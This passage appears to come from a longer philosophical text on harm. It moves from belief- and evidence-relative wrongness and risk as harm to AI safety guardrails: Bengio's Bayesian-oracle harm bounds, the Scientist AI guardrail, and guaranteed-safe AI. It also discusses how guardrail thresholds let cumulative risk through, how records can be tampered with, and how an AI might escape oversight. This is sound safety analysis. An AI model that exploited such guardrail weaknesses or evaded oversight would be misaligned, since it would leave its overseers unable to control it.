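- It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true.
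- It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

Suppose a man takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that someone has poisoned it. His act is wrong relative to his beliefs, but not relative to the facts, because it saves the baby's life. Now suppose instead that he sees a warning on the wrapper, fails to draw the obvious conclusion, and kindly leaves the baby its candy. This is wrong relative to his evidence, though not relative to his beliefs.

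We can divide harm in the same way. If Jill gambles on the red drug and it cures John, she does him no fact-relative harm, although the expected harm given her evidence was 75. If she gambled because of a baseless hunch that red was the cure, the expected harm given her beliefs may have been close to zero.

### Whether Jill does wrong by playing safe

Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), argues that our obligations depend on our evidence. He thinks a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong overall. If Jill were obligated to do what is in fact best, she would know that giving the safe drug was wrong. But a conscientious doctor would give it without hesitation, so Jill can't be obligated to do what is in fact best. Zimmerman used to hold the opposite view and says this case changed his mind.

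Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends the view that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts rather than the person's evidence. He imagines Chen, who can flip a light switch to help someone find her wallet. Chen doesn't know that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Graham says that someone who holds this view can call flipping the switch wrong without blaming Chen, just as it is wrong but blameless to take someone else's jacket because it looks identical to your own. Chen would even deserve blame for *not* flipping the switch, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to help for no reason.

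Richard Chappell explains in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) that Graham thinks a conscientious person would accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a much graver one. On this view, Jill does slightly wrong by giving the safe drug, but she is right to prefer that to an even chance of killing John.

Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, objects that Zimmerman's argument would also defeat Zimmerman's own view. In Smith's example, Harry, another doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. The worst possible outcome has a value of −30 without treatment, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. Either treatment could leave the patient unable to use a hand. Harry has no idea how likely the outcomes are. A reliable colleague tells him only that leaving the tremor untreated does not have the highest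 expected value. It still seems sensible for Harry to leave it untreated, though he would then knowingly do what is wrong on Zimmerman's view.

Smith also asks why certainty should matter so much. Suppose Jill were 99.998% sure that obligations depend on the facts. She would almost certainly be doing wrong by giving the safe drug, yet it would still be the wise choice. It is hard to see why removing the last 0.002% of doubt should change that.

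The strongest evidence for Graham's view comes from advice. Suppose you have promised to turn on a light at six, and all your evidence indicates that it isn't six yet. A friend who knows that it is six tells you that you must turn on the light, and what she says seems true. But Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, replies that the friend is reporting what her own evidence supports. Chappell adds that people who know only a little more than you also give advice based on what they know, so the practice of giving advice doesn't single out the facts as the standard for what you must do.

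Chappell suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. A conscientious person ultimately cares how well things actually go, and she decides by her evidence because that gives her the best chance of a good outcome. This seems right, at least for harm. If the safe drug had an unforeseeable side effect and killed John, it would have harmed him however good Jill's evidence was. Her evidence matters to whether she should have prescribed it.

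### A risk that never comes true

If Jill gambles and cures John, she has still exposed him to an even chance of death, and some philosophers think the exposure itself is a harm. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. Suppose also that the housemate never finds out. On the counterfactual comparative account, the game harmed the housemate only if being at risk made her life go worse.

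Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that risk makes people worse off. Imposing an unwanted risk on people damages their legitimate interest in avoiding it and thwarts their preference not to face it.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek objects that this depends on which preferences count. If actual preferences count, the problem is that people often want what is bad for them. If the preferences of a fully informed person count, the risk disappears, because she would know that the chamber was empty. Bowen thinks Finkelstein could answer by considering the preferences of someone who knows the odds but not the outcome. Even so, Bowen concludes that risk is harmful in few cases, if any.

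Oberdiek agrees with Finkelstein that risk can be a harm, but for a different reason. He thinks people need enough acceptable options to plan their own lives. If someone lays a trap on a path, people lose the option of walking there safely, even if they never go that way.

Rowe rejects both accounts in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021). In Rowe's example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but the round is a blank. Rowe argues that the one-in-six risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it can't take away Adam's options as a trap would.

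Rowe then considers a risk that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Beth's lottery machine will fire a loaded gun at Adam if it draws ball 13 from a set of twenty. The risk exists only while the balls are tumbling, so if it harms Adam, it must do so then. But suppose a perfect predictor knows that ball 13 will not come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine.

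This argument is weaker if the draw is truly random, since nobody could then predict it from its causes. But there is another reason to doubt that risk is a harm. Suppose six people each face a one-in-six risk of death, and one of them dies. If each risk counted as a sixth of a death, the six risks would add up to one death, and the actual death would bring the total harm to two.

Denying that the housemate was harmed does not excuse the woman with the gun because, as Rowe points out, an act can wrong someone without harming her. The state can also forbid Russian roulette under Mill's principle, because a ban prevents the games that end in death. The main practical difference concerns compensation. Adar and Perry (2022) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that negligence law gives no redress for mere exposure to risk, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable, and they think the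 law should reconsider this.

### Five million headaches

Alastair Norcross used small risks to argue that people's judgements about which harms are greater go round in a circle. He compares three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Norcross thinks most people would judge the death worse than the headaches, however many there were. They would judge the headaches worse than the risks, since they see nothing wrong with five million people driving to buy headache tablets, even if each drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. But if a poisonous gas exposed each of five million people in a city to the same risk, they would judge that worse than one death.

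Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the tiny risk of driving as zero because driving is familiar, but exaggerate the risk from a frightening new gas. To represent this, Beckers and colleagues multiply the harm in each possible situation by a *weight* *w*(*p*) instead of the situation's probability *p*, and add up the results. If *w* is zero for the drive but more than one in a million for the gas, the headaches are worse than the drives and the gas is worse than the death. There is no circle, because the drives and the gas are different events with different weighted harms.

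This may explain what people feel, but about five people die in either case. The difference matters in Beckers and colleagues' own example of a driverless car. A trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. A prompt arrival is worth 1, a later one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. The expected utility is about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, but most people prefer the faster car even when they know the figures. If the tiny probabilities are given zero weight, the faster car does less harm.

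A manufacturer whose cars make a billion trips should expect 1,000 deaths at the speed limit and 500 at the lower speed, so it can't reasonably treat those probabilities as zero. Beckers and colleagues mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and that more people died as a result. A weighting that reproduces such choices can help predict what people will do, but it is a poor rule for a machine to follow.

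Adding up expected harms also removes the circle. If one death is worse than five million headaches, the five expected deaths from driving are worse too, so people are wrong about the headache tablets. But addition implies that enough headaches would be worse than a death. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on one person or a small group, but enough headaches would outweigh any fixed penalty.

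### Whose evidence counts when a machine acts

Jill's evidence was everything she could find out about the drugs. When a machine chooses, several parties may each hold part of the relevant evidence. Suppose a machine treats John, and this time the blue drug is the cure.

- The machine's own model puts the probability that red is the cure at 99%.
- The designer has test results showing that, for complaints like John's, the model picks the right drug only half the time.
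- John doesn't know which drug is the cure either, but he does know that the safe drug contains something that makes him seriously ill. For him its value is −60. Nobody has asked him about this.
- A court learns all the facts afterwards.

One of the risky drugs always offers a complete cure, so we can measure the expected harm of each option by how far its expected value falls below 50:

| Evidence | Red | Blue | Safe drug | No drug | Least harmful |
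|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's | 1.5 | 148.5 | 10 | 50 | Red |
| The designer's | 75 | 75 | 10 | 50 | Safe drug |
| John's | 75 | 75 | 110 | 50 | No drug |
| The court's | 150 | 0 | 110 | 50 | Blue |

The machine gives John the red drug and he dies. Each party recommends a different option, though none has made an arithmetic error.

The court's figures show what John lost, but they could not have guided the choice, because nobody knew beforehand that blue was the cure. The machine's figures explain why it chose red. It seems best to judge the decision to let the machine choose by combining the designer's evidence with John's. The designer already had the test results, and the machine could have asked John about his past reactions. The combined evidence favours giving no drug until someone finds out more.

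Mason defends a similar standard for people. She bases it on what a *reasonable* agent would believe in the circumstances, because an agent's actual beliefs may be crazy and perfect rationality is too much to ask. The standard is harder to apply to a machine, because what it can find out depends on how people built it. One could ask instead what a reasonable designer would have enabled the machine to find out.

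### What outsiders can infer about a machine's beliefs

Judging a machine by its own model requires knowing what that model implies. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer can learn about this by watching what an agent does. They define the harm of a decision *d*, compared with a default decision *d*₀ in circumstances *c*, as

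Ω = E[max(0, *Y*(*d*₀) − *Y*(*d*)) | *c*],

where *Y* is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. This resembles the formula that Richens and colleagues used for the two treatments, but the average E is taken over the agent's *internal* model. Ω is therefore the harm the agent expects to do, whether or not it is right.

They make three main assumptions. The agent acts as if a structural causal model guided it, whatever is going on inside. It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model. It is also *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each decision in the environment where people observe it. The observers also see the outcomes and know what the agent is trying to maximise.

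Even then, observers can only put the same limits on Ω as a trial puts on the true harm. If a drug raises survival from 50% to 80%, a grounded agent might believe the drug harms nobody or that it harms 20% of patients. The agent would prescribe the drug in either case, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it expects the drug to kill anyone.

The formula in Bellot and colleagues' theorem appears to contain an error, because it doesn't match their definition. In this example it gives limits of 30% and 50%, which are the correct limits for the share of patients who would survive with or without the drug. If everyone survived either way, the formula would give a harm of 100% when the true figure is zero. The definition leads to the trial's limits, so the general conclusion that behaviour reveals only a range still holds.

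An observer can learn even less about fairness from an agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call an agent's decision fair if, according to its model, the outcome would have been equally good had the person belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. They prove that an observer can never rule out that the agent believes its decisions are fair, and can never show that it believes they are even close to fair.

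Predicting what an agent will do in a new setting can be just as hard. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects may depend on blood pressure. Two causal models fit the training data, in which 60% of patients did well on the first treatment and 40% on the second. The AI must then choose for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, 80% of these patients will do well on the first treatment and 20% on the second, while under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

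Observers can sometimes rule out a decision from the agent's behaviour, and watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule out anything if they know only that something about the new environment has changed, not how.

Real agents may not meet the assumptions. The machine that treated John was not grounded, since it was 99% sure of something it got right half the time. Bellot and colleagues show how to allow for limited errors in an agent's beliefs, for imperfect maximising, and for an agent that pursues something slightly different from what observers measure. Each allowance makes the conclusions less precise. Their limits apply only to what observers can learn from behaviour, so examining a machine's internal workings could still reveal more.

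### Ignorance and bad luck

If we judged the machine only by its own model, the model's errors would excuse it. The expected harm of giving John the red drug was only 1.5 under that model, because the model was badly wrong. This standard would give a company a reason not to test its machines, since a machine that had never learned about a danger would count as doing no harm.

Judging harm by evidence instead of beliefs helps, but not if the evidence is poor. Zimmerman, who counts evidence about values as well as facts, accepts that someone with a badly skewed upbringing could be *obligated* to do great evil. Similarly, the evidence available to a machine trained on records that left out every fatal reaction might strongly support using a dangerous drug. The objection is then to how people gathered the evidence. Jill's case gives a way to measure what better evidence is worth. A test that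 identified the cure would raise John's expected value from 40 to 50, so it would be worth running if its drawbacks amounted to less than 10. Someone who skips a valuable test with few drawbacks can't fairly use the resulting ignorance as an excuse.

The opposite worry is that judging by the facts means blaming people for bad luck. Suppose two identical machines give the same well-tested drug to similar patients, and one patient dies of a one-in-a-million reaction. Only one machine did harm in fact, but its design and decision were no worse than the other's. Graham's distinction between wrongdoing and blame answers this worry by letting us say that the drug harmed the patient without concluding that anyone deserves blame.

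Luck still affects who pays. Under negligence law, a careless company owes nothing if its machine happens to hurt nobody, while an equally careless company whose machine injures someone may owe millions. This difference is hard to defend as a judgement of the two companies, but compensation also has to go to someone who has lost something.

Judging harm by the facts also lets people find out that a machine's evidence is bad. If the designer reviewed 100 cases like John's using only the machine's own model, every decision would look reasonable and the designer would expect about one death in total, but counting the patients who actually died would give about 50.

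## A predictor that blocks harmful outputs: whether a guarantee needs a trusted world model

The machine that killed John relied on one model, which assigned 99% probability to something it got right half the time. A designer could add a second system that predicts how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks those that are too risky. But the designer would then need a reason to trust the second system's predictions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a guarantee that holds even though nobody knows which model of the world is right.

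They imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. In a majority vote, the others could outvote that member. If the committee instead rejects every action whose risk its most pessimistic member puts above a set limit, the true risk of any action it allows can't exceed that limit. But a large committee will nearly always include someone who predicts disaster, so theories that fit the data badly have to count for less.

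### The bound

A theory here gives a probability for everything the system might observe and a probability of harm for each action. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. The system starts with a *prior* probability for each theory. As data come in, it raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the probability of the others. The updated probability is called the *posterior* probability.

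Let π be the prior of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δπ, however long the system runs. The data can be misleading for a while, but a very misleading run is unlikely when the true theory generates them. The true theory's posterior times the harm it predicts can't exceed the largest such product among all the theories, so dividing by δπ gives a limit:

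true probability of harm ≤ max(posterior × predicted harm) / (δπ).

Suppose π = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so that δπ = 0.0005. To guarantee that the probability of harm is at most 1%, each theory's posterior times the probability of harm it predicts must be at most 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.000005. A theory that is certain of harm can have a posterior of at most five in a million, and a theory with a posterior of 0.5 can predict a probability of harm of at most one in 100,000.

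This rule blocks many actions that are much safer than the limit requires. Suppose the true theory has reached a posterior of 0.9 and gives harm a probability of 0.1%. The product is 0.0009 and the bound is 1.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A second version of the bound drops the least plausible theories and takes the highest harm that any remaining theory predicts. You list the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. If α is below δπ, the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. Here is an example with α = 0.0004:

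| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.0009 | Yes |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.5% | 0.0005 | Yes |
| C | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.00005 | No |

The bound is now 0.5%, so the action can go ahead. But even a posterior of 0.001 would keep theory C on the list and raise the bound to 50%, which could block the action.

### Whether the truth is among the theories

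Both versions assume that the true theory is one of those the system considers. They also require a value for π, which nobody knows. If a designer assumes 0.01 and the true value is 0.0001, the first version guarantees only that the probability of harm is at most 100%.

More data doesn't always help, because two theories can predict the same observations but imply different amounts of harm. In the two worlds of the theorem on outcome-only objectives, for example, drug A harms either nobody or 20% of patients. Observations never change the relative probability of two such theories. A cautious system that keeps both will treat drug A as harming 20% of patients, and will prefer drug B, which harms 10%, even if drug A is harmless.

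Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with records. The variable for harm is 1 when harm occurs under one theory, and 1 when someone *records* that harm has occurred under a rival theory. No data can distinguish the two theories while the records are accurate, and once the records are wrong, the rival fits the data better. They propose keeping both theories under consideration. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the system can try to block the first attempt to tamper.

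The experiment tested the bounds on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Even a safeguard given the true theory did badly when it allowed a 10% risk on each pull, since 25 pulls at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. The test was also easy, because there were at most 1,024 theories to consider and the true one was always among them.

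### The Scientist AI guardrail

Bengio has since developed a different design, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of evidence. The network treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, not as evidence that the claim is true. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which is meant to keep the network from developing goals of its own.

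A *guardrail* then uses the predictor to decide whether to release an output. For a harmful event *H*, it calculates

max(0, logit *P*(*H* if released) − logit *P*(*H* if withheld)),

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), also called the log-odds. If the result reaches a chosen threshold, the system withholds the output.

The designers choose a harmful event, *H*, such as the system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining too much power. This lets Bengio and colleagues avoid choosing a mathematical definition of harm, but someone still has to choose the event. They admit that finding one that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions, though they think a guardrail can work with less. Disputes about baselines can also recur over the wording of *H*. One of their examples is severe harm to the mental health of a number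 of "initially healthy users", which seems to exclude someone who was already ill and got much worse. Because *H* either happens or doesn't, an event defined as more than 50 deaths also treats 51 deaths and 5,000 alike.

Withholding the output is the baseline, much like the inaction baselines for the vase. The use of log-odds makes the guardrail strict about some increases in risk and lenient about others:

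| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 89% | 91% | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail blocks an output that adds a one-in-a-million chance of harm and releases one that adds ten percentage points. This threshold makes sense for a catastrophe that would otherwise almost never happen, but much less for harm that is already likely. In the last row, the poisoner can try eleven companies' models, and each company's guardrail would release the recipe because the other ten make the attack likely anyway.

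Many small increases can also add up. If 100 outputs each raise the log-odds by 0.09, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 releases them all. Together they could raise a risk of one in a million to about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggest dividing it among the outputs.

### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a *dangerous* predictor, meaning one whose guarded outputs would together raise the log-odds of *H* by more than the limit for the whole deployment. If all possible predictors are grouped by their training score, this chance is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training and *C* is the most by which training multiplies that share.

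Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly, so the result depends on arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because training doesn't reward harmful effects, and that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could cause *H* only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance that all 10,000 occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

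But a predictor that fails to recognise one style of manipulation may make the same mistake with every user. The relevant chance is then the chance that the predictor has this flaw, which could be close to 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the example gives little reason to think that *R* is tiny.

The theorem also concerns evidence-relative harm, because it measures danger by what the evidence supports. This separates a predictor's own errors from gaps in the evidence, and more computing power can reduce only the errors. If the records left out a drug's fatal reactions and a predictor recommended the drug as a result, the predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues accept that it is a separate question whether the evidence reveals the relevant hazards.

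They also exclude cases where people deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. That narrows what they have to prove, but the guardrail still has to predict what users will do, because the risk of releasing a recipe for poison, for example, depends on who might use it.

### When withholding an answer is dangerous

The guardrail treats withholding an output as the cautious choice. Suppose a man with chest pain asks for advice. He has a 20% chance of dying if he gets no answer, 15% with a poor answer and 5% with a good one. Both answers reduce his risk, so the guardrail would release either. But it doesn't require the good answer, or any answer, because it never counts withholding as harmful. The hospital that avoids harm by turning every patient away has the same problem.

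A fixed limit of 1%, as in the example for the earlier bound, would be even worse for him. Both answers exceed it, so the system would block both and leave him with the 20% risk.

Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding an output is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. For a self-driving car, that might be a backup system that pulls over safely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose such backups because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. The backup's behaviour then becomes the baseline, so someone has to show that the backup is safe too.

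### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, want developers of safety-critical AI to provide the kind of assurance that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their programme has three parts:

- A *world model* predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

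They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A simulator nobody can inspect ranks low, a causal model fully audited by experts ranks higher, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics ranks higher still.

One possible specification is that the AI harms nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Joseph Halpern, suggest in an appendix the definition of harm he developed with Beckers and Chockler, including its default utility. But they simplify causation to a but-for test, which would again imply that the heart attack did not harm Batman. They call the definition a starting point and admit that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

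One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Proponents reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the chance of an error is at most 0.1% at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps still supports at least about a 37% chance that the system meets the specification throughout, though this is far below the assurance that regulators expect for aircraft.

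They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that an accurate enough model is possible. But the AI might have such a model while its overseers don't. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) think it reasonable to expect that AI agents will improve faster than people's ability to model the environments those agents act in.

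The last reply is the most persuasive. Any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can challenge them. This is a reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one good enough for a guarantee.

*AI and World Models* (2026) sets an even higher standard. It argues that the model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and that nobody can prove the necessary properties if the model is a neural network. It therefore calls for symbolic AI or conventional software. Those methods are easier to check, but a complete model of people's minds would be very difficult to write by hand.

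### Doing without a trusted model

One alternative is to use only the limits that data place on the probability of harm, as a doctor can when choosing between the two treatments with the same survival rate. This works when people can repeat an action many times under controlled conditions. When an AI tries something new, there may be no relevant data, and the limits are then 0 and 100%.

Comparing averages avoids counterfactuals about individuals, but it also needs relevant data, and it misses the patients whom treatment 2 kills. Averages can also stop being accurate once people respond to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has gone a million miles without a failure. This record doesn't establish that the car will fail less than once per million miles, because human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Even if nothing changes, the record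 is weak evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one.

Caution across many models requires trusting the collection of models, though not any single one. A broader collection is more likely to include the true model, but also more likely to include one that blocks useful actions. In the slot-machine test, this trade-off was severe even with a small collection.

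Designers can also restrict what a machine does instead of predicting what will follow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Checking such a rule doesn't require a theory of what users want. These guarantees seem the most practical for the near future, but they cover only dangers that people have already identified. An expert has to know that a DNA sequence is dangerous before adding it to the list of banned sequences. The proof also depends on a model of the machine, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

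### Two games with written rules

Cryptographers have definitions of security that avoid these difficulties. On one standard definition, an encryption scheme is secure if no attacker can tell which of two messages someone has encrypted. The definition compares two games. In both, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length and receives one of them in encrypted form: the first message in Game 0 and the second in Game 1. The attacker then answers 0 or 1. The attacker's *advantage* is

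|*P*(answers 1 in Game 0) − *P*(answers 1 in Game 1)|,

and the scheme is secure if this is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power.

Suppose each message is a single 0 or 1, and the sender flips it if a secret coin lands heads. The attacker then sees a 0 half the time in both games, so the advantage is exactly zero.

Each game is the baseline for the other, and the definition specifies every move in both. The guarantee covers every feasible strategy, so nobody has to work out what the attacker wants or would otherwise have done. To define in the same way the harm of giving the poisoner his recipe, you would have to write the rules of a second game in which the model refuses. Those rules would have to specify whether he searches other websites, whether he finds the recipe there, and whether he gives up.

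The cryptographic definition works partly because it covers so little. It doesn't cover an attacker who bribes someone for the key, or whether keeping the message secret was good for anyone. Most practical schemes also rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for people. The world model can contain a set of possible behaviours rather than a prediction of what each person will do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. But if the set includes everything a person could do, hardly any useful output passes, since someone could use a saucepan to mix poison. If the set leaves out some behaviours, the designer needs a theory of human behaviour to justify excluding them. Encryption avoids this dilemma because an encrypted message is meant to be useless to every attacker,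 whereas good advice is often useful to bad people too.

### Learned models and trusted models

An AI may already contain the world model that its overseers lack. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment. For almost all decision problems of the type they study, someone who knew the best decision after every such change could reconstruct the causal model exactly. If the agent's decisions are only close to the best, the reconstruction is approximate.

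An agent's behaviour can reveal its model of the world. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above one-third. You tell an agent that you will force the weather to be dry with probability *p* and otherwise leave it alone. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella once *p* passes 0.5, the chance of rain at that point must be one-third, so the chance without your intervention is two-thirds. In their proof, Richens and Everitt also find the points at which the best decision changes, but they intervene on many variables and so recover how those variables affect one another.

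The theorem has limits that matter for harm. It applies only to an agent that makes good decisions after changes to *every* relevant variable, and nobody has tested a real agent that thoroughly. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Richens and Everitt expect that others can extend the theorem to decisions that do affect the environment.

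The model it recovers also predicts only the results of interventions, not what would have happened to a particular person. The two worlds for drug A have the same results under every treatment, so an agent could make perfect decisions without knowing which world it is in. Richens and Everitt say that the models inside capable agents can support methods based on formal definitions of harm. That is plausible for interventionist harm, but their theorem doesn't provide enough for counterfactual harm.

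Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a related result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability *p* of each change in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents.

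The guarantee is weakest for rare events, which often matter most for safety. Suppose a drug has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a fatal reaction, and an agent handles goals with up to 101 sub-goals at least half as well as possible. The error can be as large as 0.0063, about six times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about the reaction. For the formula to guarantee an error below a tenth of the probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 400,000 sub-goals equally well.

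Richens, Abel and colleagues add that their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that even when an agent uses an accurate model, errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally as well as use for prediction.

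Formal analysis can show what a model implies, but people need independent evidence to find out whether the model is true. A guardrail that used the model inside John's machine would have approved the red drug, because that model gave the drug a 99% chance of curing him.
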